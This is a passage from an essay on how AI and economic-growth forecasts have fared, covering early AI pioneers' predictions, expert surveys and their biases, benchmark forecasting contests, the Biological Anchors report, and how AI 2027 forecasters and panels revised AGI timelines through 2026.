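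The slowdown in growth can explain this without any bias in the people drawing the curves. On a simple hyperbola, the time left until the singularity is one divided by the growth rate. If the economy grew at a steady 3 percent, anyone who fitted a simple hyperbola to its latest size and growth rate would put the singularity 33 years ahead, whatever the year. Population growth of 2.1 percent in 1968 pointed to a singularity about 48 years later, in 2016. By 2020 the rate had halved, and the same calculation pointed to about 2115. Fits to the whole of history move less because they also use the older data, which stay the same.

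The predicted date seems to have behaved differently while growth was still accelerating. Von Foerster and his colleagues said that Charlemagne could have predicted their date to within 300 years from the evidence of his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They did not show their calculations, so Roodman's results are better evidence. Nineteenth-century growth was faster than the earlier data implied, so someone who redrew the curve in 1913 should have got an earlier date than someone who drew it in 1800. A method that always put the singularity a fixed number of years ahead would have given a later date in 1913.

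The published curves are also a selected group. A researcher whose curve put the singularity thousands of years away would have had less reason to publish it, and newspapers would have had less reason to report it. The table may therefore exaggerate how often such curves put the singularity in the near future.

Roodman's date can be tested before 2047. His fitted line reaches $500 trillion ten years before the singularity and $30.7 quadrillion one year before, which implies an annual growth rate of about 1.8 divided by the number of years left. The implied rate was about 6 percent in 2019 and is about 9 percent at the end of 2026. The world economy grew by an average of 3.7 percent a year between 2000 and 2019. Unless growth speeds up sharply, new fits will push the singularity back again.

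## Have dated AI forecasts come out too early or too late?

Roodman's date of 2047 came from a formula, but most people who have dated human-level AI have relied on their own judgement. The oldest of these forecasts are nearly seventy years old, and the best-known early ones gave dates that were far too soon. Since 2020, forecasters have more often been surprised by how soon AI systems reached a given score.

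### The pioneers' dates

In November 1957 the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon told an audience of operations researchers that the world now contained "machines that think, that learn, and that create". He wrote the talk with Allen Newell. In *Heuristic Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell (1958) predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics valued. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them.

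IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) points out that this took 40 years and vastly more powerful machines. Simon still defended his predictions in Rapaport and Simon (1998), an email exchange with a philosopher, calling them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and saying he would make them again for the same reasons. His defence is fair if forecasts are judged only on what happens and not on when, but the chess prediction's timeline was too short by a factor of four.

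Chess also turned out to be a poor milestone. Some of the first AI researchers believed that a program able to play great chess would reveal the principles behind all intelligent behaviour, according to a history quoted in Muehlhauser's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016). Deep Blue, however, could only play chess. Even if a computer had become champion in 1967, general intelligence would not have followed soon.

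Simon's most quoted prediction dates from 1960, when he wrote that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser points out that Simon still expected people to keep the jobs in which they had the greatest relative advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with others face to face. Simon was therefore forecasting both what machines could do and how employers would use them. The first forecast failed, because in 1980 machines could do only a small part of human work.

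In 1959 the British mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between 13 and 30 years. His guess assumed that people would build one within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 his date was 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, in about 1994, give or take ten years. His central date had moved 15 years later in 11 years, though his target had also become more demanding. Good stated his uncertainty more carefully than most forecasters of the time, but even the latest date in his range, 2004, passed without such a machine.

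Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. People more often repeat a bolder forecast from a 1970 *Life* magazine article, which quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article contained clear errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald" and claiming that a robot that could barely manage a straight corridor could explore the Moon for months. The quotation may therefore be unreliable evidence of how foolish early forecasts were.

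### Dates from computer hardware

By the 1990s, computers had been getting cheaper and faster at a steady rate for decades, and forecasters could extend that trend. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, relied largely on it to predict greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He knew that AI enthusiasts had been making similar claims for thirty years, so to keep his own date from receding, he added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

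The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how much computing power would match the brain, and in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) he expected cheap machines to have that much in the 2020s. A year later, in *Rise of the Robots*, he predicted that by 2010 human-sized robots with roughly the mental abilities of a lizard would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. Robots with human intellectual abilities would follow by 2040. In 2010 the typical household robot was a small disc that vacuumed floors. Moravec had become more cautious by then. Grace (2015) notes that in 2009 he thought closing the gap would take another 20 to 30 years.

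AI Impacts, a project that studies AI timelines, reconstructs in its summary *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* how Ray Kurzweil used computing power to date the singularity to 2045. He expected $1,000 to buy about 10<sup>17</sup> computations per second by the early 2030s, and combined this with a guess about how much computing it would take to transform society. He also predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Chatbots have already passed five-minute versions of the test, so that date could turn out to be slightly too late, but the forecast is still open for a stricter version.

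| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Target | Date named | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | Computer chess champion | 1967 | 10 |
| Good | 1959 | Really useful artificial brain | 1979 | 20 |
| Good | 1970 | Ultraintelligent machine | 1994 | 24 |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2023 | 30 |
| Moravec | 1999 | Robot with human intellectual abilities | 2040 | 41 |
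| Kurzweil | 2005 | Passing the Turing test | 2029 | 24 |

Kurzweil has kept the same date for a machine passing the Turing test. If he had always predicted that it was 24 years away, his date would now be 2050.

### What most researchers expected in 1972

The famous forecasters were not typical. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) published a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near AI. Asked how long it would take to build a computing system with adult human-level intelligence, 27 percent said 20 years or less, 32 percent said 50 years and 42 percent said longer. Michie offered these figures as samples of opinion and said nobody yet had an objective basis for predicting how fast AI would develop.

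The median answer was therefore 50 years, or 2022. Grace (2015) observes in *Michie and overoptimism* that almost every later survey produced a nearer median, usually 30 to 40 years away. The comparison is rough because the poll seems to have offered only five answers, so someone who thought 35 years most likely might have chosen 50. Michie also said little about how the poll worked, and AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* could not establish whether he ran it himself.

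The quarter who said 20 years or less were clearly too early. Whether the median forecast of 2022 was also too early depends on what counts as adult human intelligence. It might seem a remarkably good guess if a system only has to discuss almost any subject and write working programs, since ChatGPT appeared that November, but it was too early if the system must also be able to run a household or learn a trade.

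Other researchers of the period declined to give a narrow date. In 1977 John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", said that human-level AI needed conceptual breakthroughs and might take five to 500 years. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued in 1965 that the methods then in use would not lead to general intelligence, and Muehlhauser considers that critique largely correct. By the mid-1970s, most AI researchers seem to have realised that the problem was much harder than the pioneers had thought. The enthusiasm of the early 1980s was mainly about "expert systems", programs for narrow commercial tasks such as configuring computer orders.

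### Is AI always 20 years away?

In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) looked for patterns in a larger collection of 257 predictions, which researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI, had gathered. Of these, 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single date, using the middle of any range. Of the 62 predictions that the paper attributed to experts, 21 placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction, as did 13 of the 33 attributed to non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala found the two groups so similar that they saw no sign that expertise helped.

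The comparison between experts and non-experts relied on a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the public data had no column recording who was an expert, but did have one called "expert authority", one of eight that described how a person had reached a prediction. The label seems to have covered experts who gave no reason beyond their own intuition, and non-experts who relied on what experts had told them. The comparison treated the 62 predictions with this label as the expert ones, so an AI researcher who justified a date with a model or an argument counted as a non-expert. Good, Kurzweil and Moravec each appeared in both groups, because they had made several predictions and given reasons for only some of them.

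Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the kind of person who had made them:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54 percent | 8 percent |
| Other AI researchers | 27 percent | 23 percent |
| Futurists | 47 percent | 20 percent |
| Others | 13 percent | 50 percent |
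| Everyone | 36 percent | 22 percent |

The groups are small, but the results undermine the claim, which Sarma and colleagues repeat, that experts and non-experts predict alike. AGI researchers were about twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect AI in 10 to 25 years.

After the correction, the forecasts still cluster at around 20 years away. This cluster is less informative about chronocentrism than it appears, because most of the predictions came from a few circles of people over a short time. Muehlhauser examined an edited version of the collection, in which 18 of the 65 individual forecasts came from a close network of futurists that formed in the 1990s and another 23 came from one person's interviews in 2011 and 2012. Only five came from the earliest AI scientists, and the search had found just three published between 1971 and 1992. To show that every generation puts AI 20 years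 away, researchers would need many forecasts from each generation.

Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 predictions that had already failed had a similar spread to the rest, and suggested that newer forecasts might share the same faults. But a prediction from 1970 could have failed by 2012 only if it named a date less than 42 years ahead, so the failed predictions were bound to cluster around fairly short time spans.

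### Do forecasters expect AI just before they die?

Some people suspect a more personal motive. In 2007 Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, proposed that people predict that a technology that could save their lives will arrive shortly before they expect to die. He called this the "Maes-Garreau law", after computer scientist Pattie Maes and writer Joel Garreau.

Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these, or 22 percent, placed AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death, before or after. If the gaps between predicted AI and expected death had been spread evenly over 60 years, about nine would have fallen in that ten-year window by chance. With so few predictions, the difference of three could easily be luck.

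A better test would compare forecasters of different ages in the same year. If the law were true, a 70-year-old would usually name a date decades earlier than a 30-year-old would. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) concludes that the law probably has no substantial effect on AI forecasts.

### Who makes forecasts, and who joins AI companies

The same assessment gives more weight to two other distortions. It estimates that median dates from public statements are up to a decade earlier than those from surveys, partly because near dates are more likely to be published. It also estimates that groups of optimists name dates about two decades too early. People who think AGI is within reach are more likely to make a career of it, and so become the experts journalists consult. Both figures are informed guesses, but Armstrong's corrected table fits the second.

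Sceptics also leave fewer records. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications did not mention how soon machines might match people, and he suggests that researchers who doubted rapid progress had less reason to write about it. The predictions collected may also reflect the social circles of the people who searched for them. Searchers from academic machine learning might have found a different set.

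An AI company selects its staff in a similar way. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, with American adults. Of the staff who responded, 91 percent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39 percent of the public. More than half the staff, but only 5 percent of American workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then.

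Selection could produce a gap like this even if working at Anthropic changed nobody's mind. Someone who expects such discoveries by 2030 has a stronger reason to apply for a job there than someone who expects them in 2080. Staff also see research before the public does, and many do work that AI is already good at. Among people who used AI at work, 59 percent of staff and 26 percent of the public said it cut a task to a quarter of the usual time or less. Employees may also own shares whose value depends on rapid progress, which would give them a reason to believe in it.

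PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the survey, gives the sample as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults and reports that the two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. This makes it less likely that the public was simply unaware of the latest systems. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected more unemployment, and the relationship was almost equally strong. The groups therefore seem to disagree mostly about how fast AI will improve and how much time it will save.

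A company could measure selection directly by asking applicants for their timelines before they started work and again a year later. If new employees had already given near dates as applicants, selection would explain much of the gap. Neither result would show who was right, but the answers to the 2030 questions will soon be available.

### Forecasts since 2020 that can be scored

Recent forecasters have often predicted scores on benchmarks, standard sets of problems for testing AI systems. These forecasts have dates and numbers, so nobody has to decide afterwards what the forecaster meant.

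In 2021 the Berkeley statistician Jacob Steinhardt arranged a forecasting contest on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, on which the best system then scored about 7 percent. The combined forecast for June 2022 was 12.7 percent. That month Google announced Minerva, a system that scored 50.3 percent, roughly what the forecasters had expected in 2025. They also predicted 57.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, and the result was 67.5 percent. Progress was slower than forecast on a test of whether image classifiers could resist deliberate tampering.

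A larger exercise in 2022 brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI and climate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that they had assigned to what later happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3 percent | 21.4 percent |
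| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2 percent | 25 percent |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1 percent | 43.5 percent |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3 percent | 8.6 percent |

Both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The four errors are not independent, because the same advances in language models raised all the scores. Someone who underestimated those models in 2022 would have guessed too low on all four.

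The Olympiad question asked in which year AI would win gold, so the institute could score it by 2025 only if AI had already won. This leaves the question open to the "surprisingly early" bias that Hoga and Lehmann describe. The three benchmark questions asked about scores by a set date, so they are better evidence that forecasters expected too little progress.

The same participants were too optimistic about two climate technologies. The median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts, but the actual price was $7.50. Participants also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. A general reluctance to imagine change therefore seems unlikely to have caused them to underestimate AI.

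For 2025 there is a survey of a very different group. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed predictions that 421 people had made around the start of that year for the website AI Digest. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Their median forecasts were as follows:

| Measure | At the time | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
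|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing software | 71.7 percent | 88 percent | 80.9 percent |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 35 percent | 62 percent | 82 percent |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5 percent | 60 percent | 72.6 percent |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24 percent | 40 percent | 40.7 percent |

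People who expected rapid change came close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, but expected too much progress on SWE-bench Verified and too little on Cybench and OSWorld. They had an easier task than the earlier forecasters because they were looking only a year ahead. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later, so accuracy on next year's scores did not favour either side of the argument over timelines.

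The respondents' record on risks was mixed. They gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse from medium to high, and it did. Many had doubted that models could give useful help to people with little training. But they correctly thought it more likely than not that OpenAI would raise its ratings for cybersecurity and model autonomy.

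### Why Biological Anchors pointed to the 2050s

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy completed the Biological Anchors report, the most detailed AI timeline of its day. It estimated when developers could afford to train transformative AI with existing kinds of methods. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the forecast's inputs with later measurements.

Cotra first had to estimate how much computing it would take to train such a system. Nobody knew, so she used several comparisons with biology. One started from the computing power of a human brain, and another from all the computation that animal brains had performed during evolution. She weighted these possibilities and asked when developers would have enough "effective computing", which is the amount of computing they use multiplied by how efficiently their training methods use it.

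In simplified form, let *R* be the effective computing required, *A* the amount available now and *g* the factor by which it grows each year. The wait in years is

log(*R*/*A*) / log(*g*).

If the requirement is a trillion times the effective computing developers have today, they would need about 22 years to reach it at 3.6-fold annual growth and about 12 years at 10.7-fold. Cotra's own calculation averaged over several requirements and did not assume constant growth. Its median was in the early 2050s.

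The inputs to Cotra's report implied growth of about 3.6-fold a year, while data that Epoch AI later collected for 2020 to 2025 put it at 10.7-fold. Cotra came close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would become cheaper, but she didn't account for developers running each training process for longer. Her largest error was assuming that algorithms, the methods developers use to train a model, would improve by about 30 percent a year, when their efficiency tripled each year. On a logarithmic scale, that error accounts for roughly three quarters of the gap between the two growth rates.

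Cotra had based it mainly on a study of image classifiers, which found that the computing needed to match an early system called AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can improve more easily on a narrow task with a clear score. Later research suggested she should have assumed faster progress instead, because matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few improvements left to find, while frontier methods still had plenty of room to improve. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on this input than on any other major one.

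In 2023 Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 the analyst John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model and got 2030. A forecaster using the same method in 2020 with better numbers would have named a much earlier date.

Cotra's forecast of transformative AI in the 2050s could still be right. *Astral Codex Ten* calls it twenty years too late, but gets that figure by comparing her date with what forecasters now believe. If today's forecasters are overweighting the present, the comparison would repeat their mistake. The data have shown that Cotra's growth rates were too low, but not that her estimates of the required computing were right. If transformative AI needs far more computing than she thought, the two errors could cancel out.

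Critics of the report also disagreed about whether the present method would last. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expected a new approach to make the report's calculation irrelevant before the 2050s. Most of the improvement in AI since 2020 has come from more computing and better use of it, as Cotra assumed. Armstrong and Sotala criticised earlier forecasters for assuming that faster hardware would be enough, without showing that AI needed no new insight. Moravec and Kurzweil made much the same assumption as Cotra, and recent progress has made it look more plausible than it did in 2012.

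### Why the direction changed

AI progressed more slowly than forecasters of the 1950s and 1960s expected, but faster than those of 2021 and 2022 expected. Embarrassment over the early forecasts may have made the field too cautious, and researchers in the 1970s did become more careful about their claims. This explanation fits the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament less well, because most of them had never worked in AI and so had not experienced that embarrassment themselves.

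Both errors could also have come from the same habit of overweighting the present, by assuming that the pace people had just seen would continue. Simon said he based his predictions on how fast research was then progressing, and the first programs had come quickly. In 2021 the best score on MATH was still very low, and forecasters expected only a modest rise. This habit would make forecasts too early after a burst of progress and too late before one.

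The later results support this only in part. In the 2022 tournament, a rule that extended recent trends did better than the typical individual forecaster across all the scored questions. Epoch AI found that some people who underestimated progress on Cybench had ignored the recent trend and reasoned from how hard the problems seemed. They would have done better if they had given recent data more weight.

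Most of the early failures were forecasts of machines with general intelligence decades ahead, while the recent surprises are about test scores a few years ahead. A forecaster could underestimate progress on every benchmark and still predict AGI too early, if high scores require less general ability than people assumed. Simon and Newell's contemporaries overestimated how much general ability chess required. The errors since 2020 are therefore a good reason to expect faster progress on tests, but a weaker reason to predict an earlier date for AGI.

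### Ability and deployment

Forecasts about self-driving cars show that a technology can work long before it is widely used. In 2016 John Zimmer, the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of its rides within five years and that private car ownership would all but end in major American cities by 2025. Waymo, a rival, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020. But in 2021, when the five years were up, human drivers still provided nearly all of Lyft's rides, and Americans in big cities still owned cars after 2025.

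Some forecasts of what the cars could do were also too early. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said in 2016 that one of its cars would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017, and none did. Moravec's forecast of household robots was also too early. Forecasters since 2020 have mostly underestimated AI on tasks done on a computer, but that pattern may not hold for machines that have to move through streets and kitchens.

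Deployment does not always lag behind forecasts. Respondents to the AI Digest survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annual revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI attributes part of the error to an outdated starting figure in the survey. Even with the right one, the common assumption that revenue would double or triple would have given at most about $19 billion. The respondents overestimated public concern about AI, however. They expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 percent did.

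An office worker can start using a new model the day it is released, but a taxi company has to buy vehicles and get permits in each city before it can replace its drivers.

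## Do AI forecasts move too much with the latest news?

Forecasters can revise an AI timeline whenever a company releases a new system, and a few now publish revisions every few months. Nobody can check the predicted dates yet, but the order and size of the revisions give some evidence of how well forecasters weigh news.

### The AI 2027 forecasters

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a future in which AI takes over programming and then AI research during 2027, and soon far exceeds human ability. They thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but their medians were later because they also gave a lot of probability to dates well after 2027. When those medians moved later still, *The Guardian* and other newspapers compared the new forecasts with 2027 rather than their earlier medians, which exaggerated the delay. The AI Futures Project, the research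 group behind the scenario, corrected them in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

That post lists past medians for two of its authors, Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland. They now define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, though some of their earlier forecasts used other definitions. The last row of the table is approximate because the group said only that both medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

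| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 in December | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Only some of these revisions were responses to news about AI. In February 2025 Kokotajlo's forecast moved from 2027 to 2028, mainly because of an argument that Lifland and a colleague were developing about the gap between passing tests and doing real work. Lifland's forecast moved to 2033 that July, after the group corrected errors in its forecasting model and a study found that AI tools had slowed programmers down. Social influences also affected Lifland's forecasts. In 2021 Lifland leaned towards later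 dates, reasoning that people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on AI safety. In mid-2024 Lifland's forecast moved three years earlier, partly because of time spent around people with shorter timelines.

The reversal in 2026 owed more to new AI systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures a system's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, based on how long the task takes a person. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their estimates of how long this takes to double from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, respectively. Kokotajlo was also impressed by the new model Claude Opus 4.6, and decided that to replace a company's programmers, AI would need to reliably do tasks that take a person one year, rather than three.

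The group's Automated Coder milestone is reached when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

Kokotajlo may have counted the same evidence twice. Opus 4.6 was one of the data points behind the faster trend, and it was also his reason for lowering the level the trend had to reach. This would be legitimate if he had learned something from using the model that METR's measurement did not capture, but the update does not say what that was.

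Other forecasters changed direction at similar times. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the probability that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028, because progress in 2025 had not been unusually fast. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, contributed the most conservative dates to *AI 2027* and thought the scenario far-fetched. A year later, its forecaster was revising those dates because many of the scenario's predictions had come close to what happened.

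Lifland and Kokotajlo also have a check that depends less on the latest release. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the numbers in their AI 2027 scenario with what had happened and found that AI was progressing at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. With more data, they raised this estimate to about 75 percent in July. They had written the predictions down in advance, so they could not change the standard to suit the news.

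### Revisions that forecasters can see coming

A rational forecaster who expects, on average, to give a higher probability next month has a reason to give a higher one today. After that adjustment, the possible rises and falls, weighted by their probabilities, add up to zero.

The direction of the next revision can still be predictable. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith (2023) gives the example of someone who is 99 percent sure who won an election and is about to read the result in a newspaper. They can be 99 percent sure that their confidence will rise by one point, but there is a 1 percent chance that it will fall by 99 points, so the expected change is zero.

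Carlsmith, writing about the risk that AI causes a catastrophe, had noticed that people became much more worried each time they tried a new model, even if they had expected it to be about that good. Suppose someone thinks the next model has an 80 percent chance of being frighteningly capable, and would put the risk of catastrophe at 50 percent if it is and 10 percent if it isn't. Their estimate today should be 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10, or 42 percent. If they say 10 percent today and jump to 50 when the model appears, they are reacting to something they had already predicted.

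Carlsmith thought he had made this mistake himself. In an earlier report he had put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5 percent and the chance of sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65 percent. Together these implied that he would put the risk at only about 8 percent if such AI existed, but he realised that he would be far more frightened than that. He thinks this happens because people know in the abstract that AI will improve but don't feel it until they see it.

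Forecasters can make the same mistake with timelines. Someone who expects time horizons to keep doubling every four months may bring their AGI date forward when the next model continues the trend, but only a little, because all they have gained is more confidence that the trend will last. If they make a large revision after every model that meets their expectations, they should have given the earlier date from the start.

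Carlsmith also explains that a rational forecaster should see at most a 1/*x* chance that a probability will ever grow to *x* times its present size. In 2021 Lifland put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at a little more than 10 percent. By April 2025 Lifland's median for AGI was 2031, which implies a probability above 50 percent by 2036. A rational forecaster at 10 percent should have seen at most a one-in-five chance of ever reaching 50. This is only a hint that Lifland started too low, because the two targets are not quite the same and events with a one-in-five chance happen often.

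Forecasters also shouldn't go back and forth too often. In a similar calculation, one of Carlsmith's readers found that a rational forecaster has less than a 0.5 percent chance of moving from 20 percent to 30 percent and back ten times in a row.

### Why median dates move later without any news

These rules apply to the probability of a fixed event, such as AGI by the end of 2027, but not necessarily to median dates. Suppose that at the start of 2023 a forecaster gives AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2024, 50 percent by the end of 2027 and 60 percent by the end of 2029. The median is the end of 2027.

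Two years pass without AGI, and nothing else changes the forecaster's mind. The 20 percent chance that the forecast gave to those years is gone, which leaves 80 percent. Half of that is 40, so the new median is the date at which the original forecast reached 20 + 40, or 60 percent, which is the end of 2029. The median is now two years later than before, and the forecaster could have said in 2023 that there was an 80 percent chance of this.

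If a forecaster gives AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2024 and a 50 percent chance by the end of 2027, the 2027 probability should fall to 37.5 percent (30/80) if AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2024, and rise to 100 percent if it has. The weighted average, 0.8 × 37.5 + 0.2 × 100, is still 50 percent. We see only the worlds in which AGI hasn't arrived yet, so even a perfectly rational forecaster will seem to us to drift towards later dates.

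Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, moved their median forecasts for AGI later by about two and a half years and three and a half years respectively. The passage of time explains only part of this shift. If the yearly chance of AGI is constant, nine months without it move the median nine months later. The rest of the shift was a response to evidence or to changes in their models, and they reversed much of it in 2026.

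This round trip looks like overreaction, but the longer record looks more like slow reaction, because it contains runs of revisions in one direction. If we leave out changes of a few months, Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row from 2021, then later twice, then earlier twice in 2026. This pattern is weak, because even if each revision were equally likely to continue or reverse the last one, a sequence of nine would contain two or fewer reversals about 14 percent of the time. Kokotajlo's medians show similar runs, but he and Lifland share a model and talk to each other, so his record adds little evidence.

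### Repeated surveys and panels

Surveys of many people depend less on any one person's habits. In AI Impacts' surveys of researchers, the forecast date for machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out in the fourteen months between them. The forecast date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years, from 2164 to 2116. In both cases the expected wait became a little over a third shorter, as if the news had led researchers to shorten all their waiting times by the same proportion.

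It is hard to say whether a third was too much. The first survey had about 700 participants from two academic venues, and the second had 2,778 from six, so some of the change could reflect who answered. The result also depends on how the answers are combined. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reanalysed the 2023 data, pooling the questions about tasks and occupations, and found that the median expert gave only a 20 percent chance of full automation by 2048 and 80 percent by 2103. A reader who compared this result with the 2022 survey's original one might think that researchers' forecasts had moved later.

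Metaculus has continuously collected forecasts of when AGI will arrive since 2020. Its main question requires a single system that can pass a long Turing test, answer expert questions, write programs and assemble a model car. In 2020, the median forecast was about 50 years away. By early 2025 it had moved up to around 2031, and it then drifted to later dates that year. Anyone can join or stop forecasting, so the median can change even if nobody changes their mind.

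The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this problem by questioning the same people repeatedly, in a panel introduced in its *Introducing LEAP*. In April and May 2026 the institute asked the panel when AI would outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Without that assumption the dates would be later, because some panellists think it might not happen this century.

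AI 2027 forecast AGI roughly 15 to 20 years sooner than the panel did that spring. Its definition of AGI is about as demanding as the panel's, so most of the gap must be real disagreement. People who follow AI news for a living may overreact to it, or the panel may underreact.

The panel's short-term forecasts suggest that it has reacted too little to news. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared these forecasts with later results. Most participants expected AI to reach a three-hour time horizon, at 80 percent reliability, by the end of 2026, and it did in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but the total had reached $100 billion by July.

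The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of those problems in September 2026. Todd had given a 7 percent chance of this by the end of 2027.

Todd, who was also on the panel, saw evidence in early 2025 that progress had sped up the year before, but could not tell whether the faster pace would last. Many of Todd's forecasts therefore fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. Augenblick and colleagues found similarly moderate revisions in the laboratory, where people reacted too little to strong evidence. But someone who thought the two trends equally likely should have forecast something in between. Such a forecast will be wrong whichever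 trend continues, so the error alone does not show that Todd misjudged the evidence.

### The revisions of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had in the past, mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR said it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published new forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* and named this estimate as their biggest source.

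They focused on a "Superhuman AI Researcher", an AI good enough that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. Now all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed AI down. They also put the chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent.

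Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's August model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 percent. Forecasters should revise substantially when something they considered so unlikely happens, but they should also check whether it has happened. Someone who trusted the August model would have concluded that the true speed-up was probably towards the lower end of METR's range. Lifland and colleagues decided instead that the model was wrong. That could be the right choice, since they had built it recently and changed it often, but it makes the new dates depend heavily on METR's central figure.

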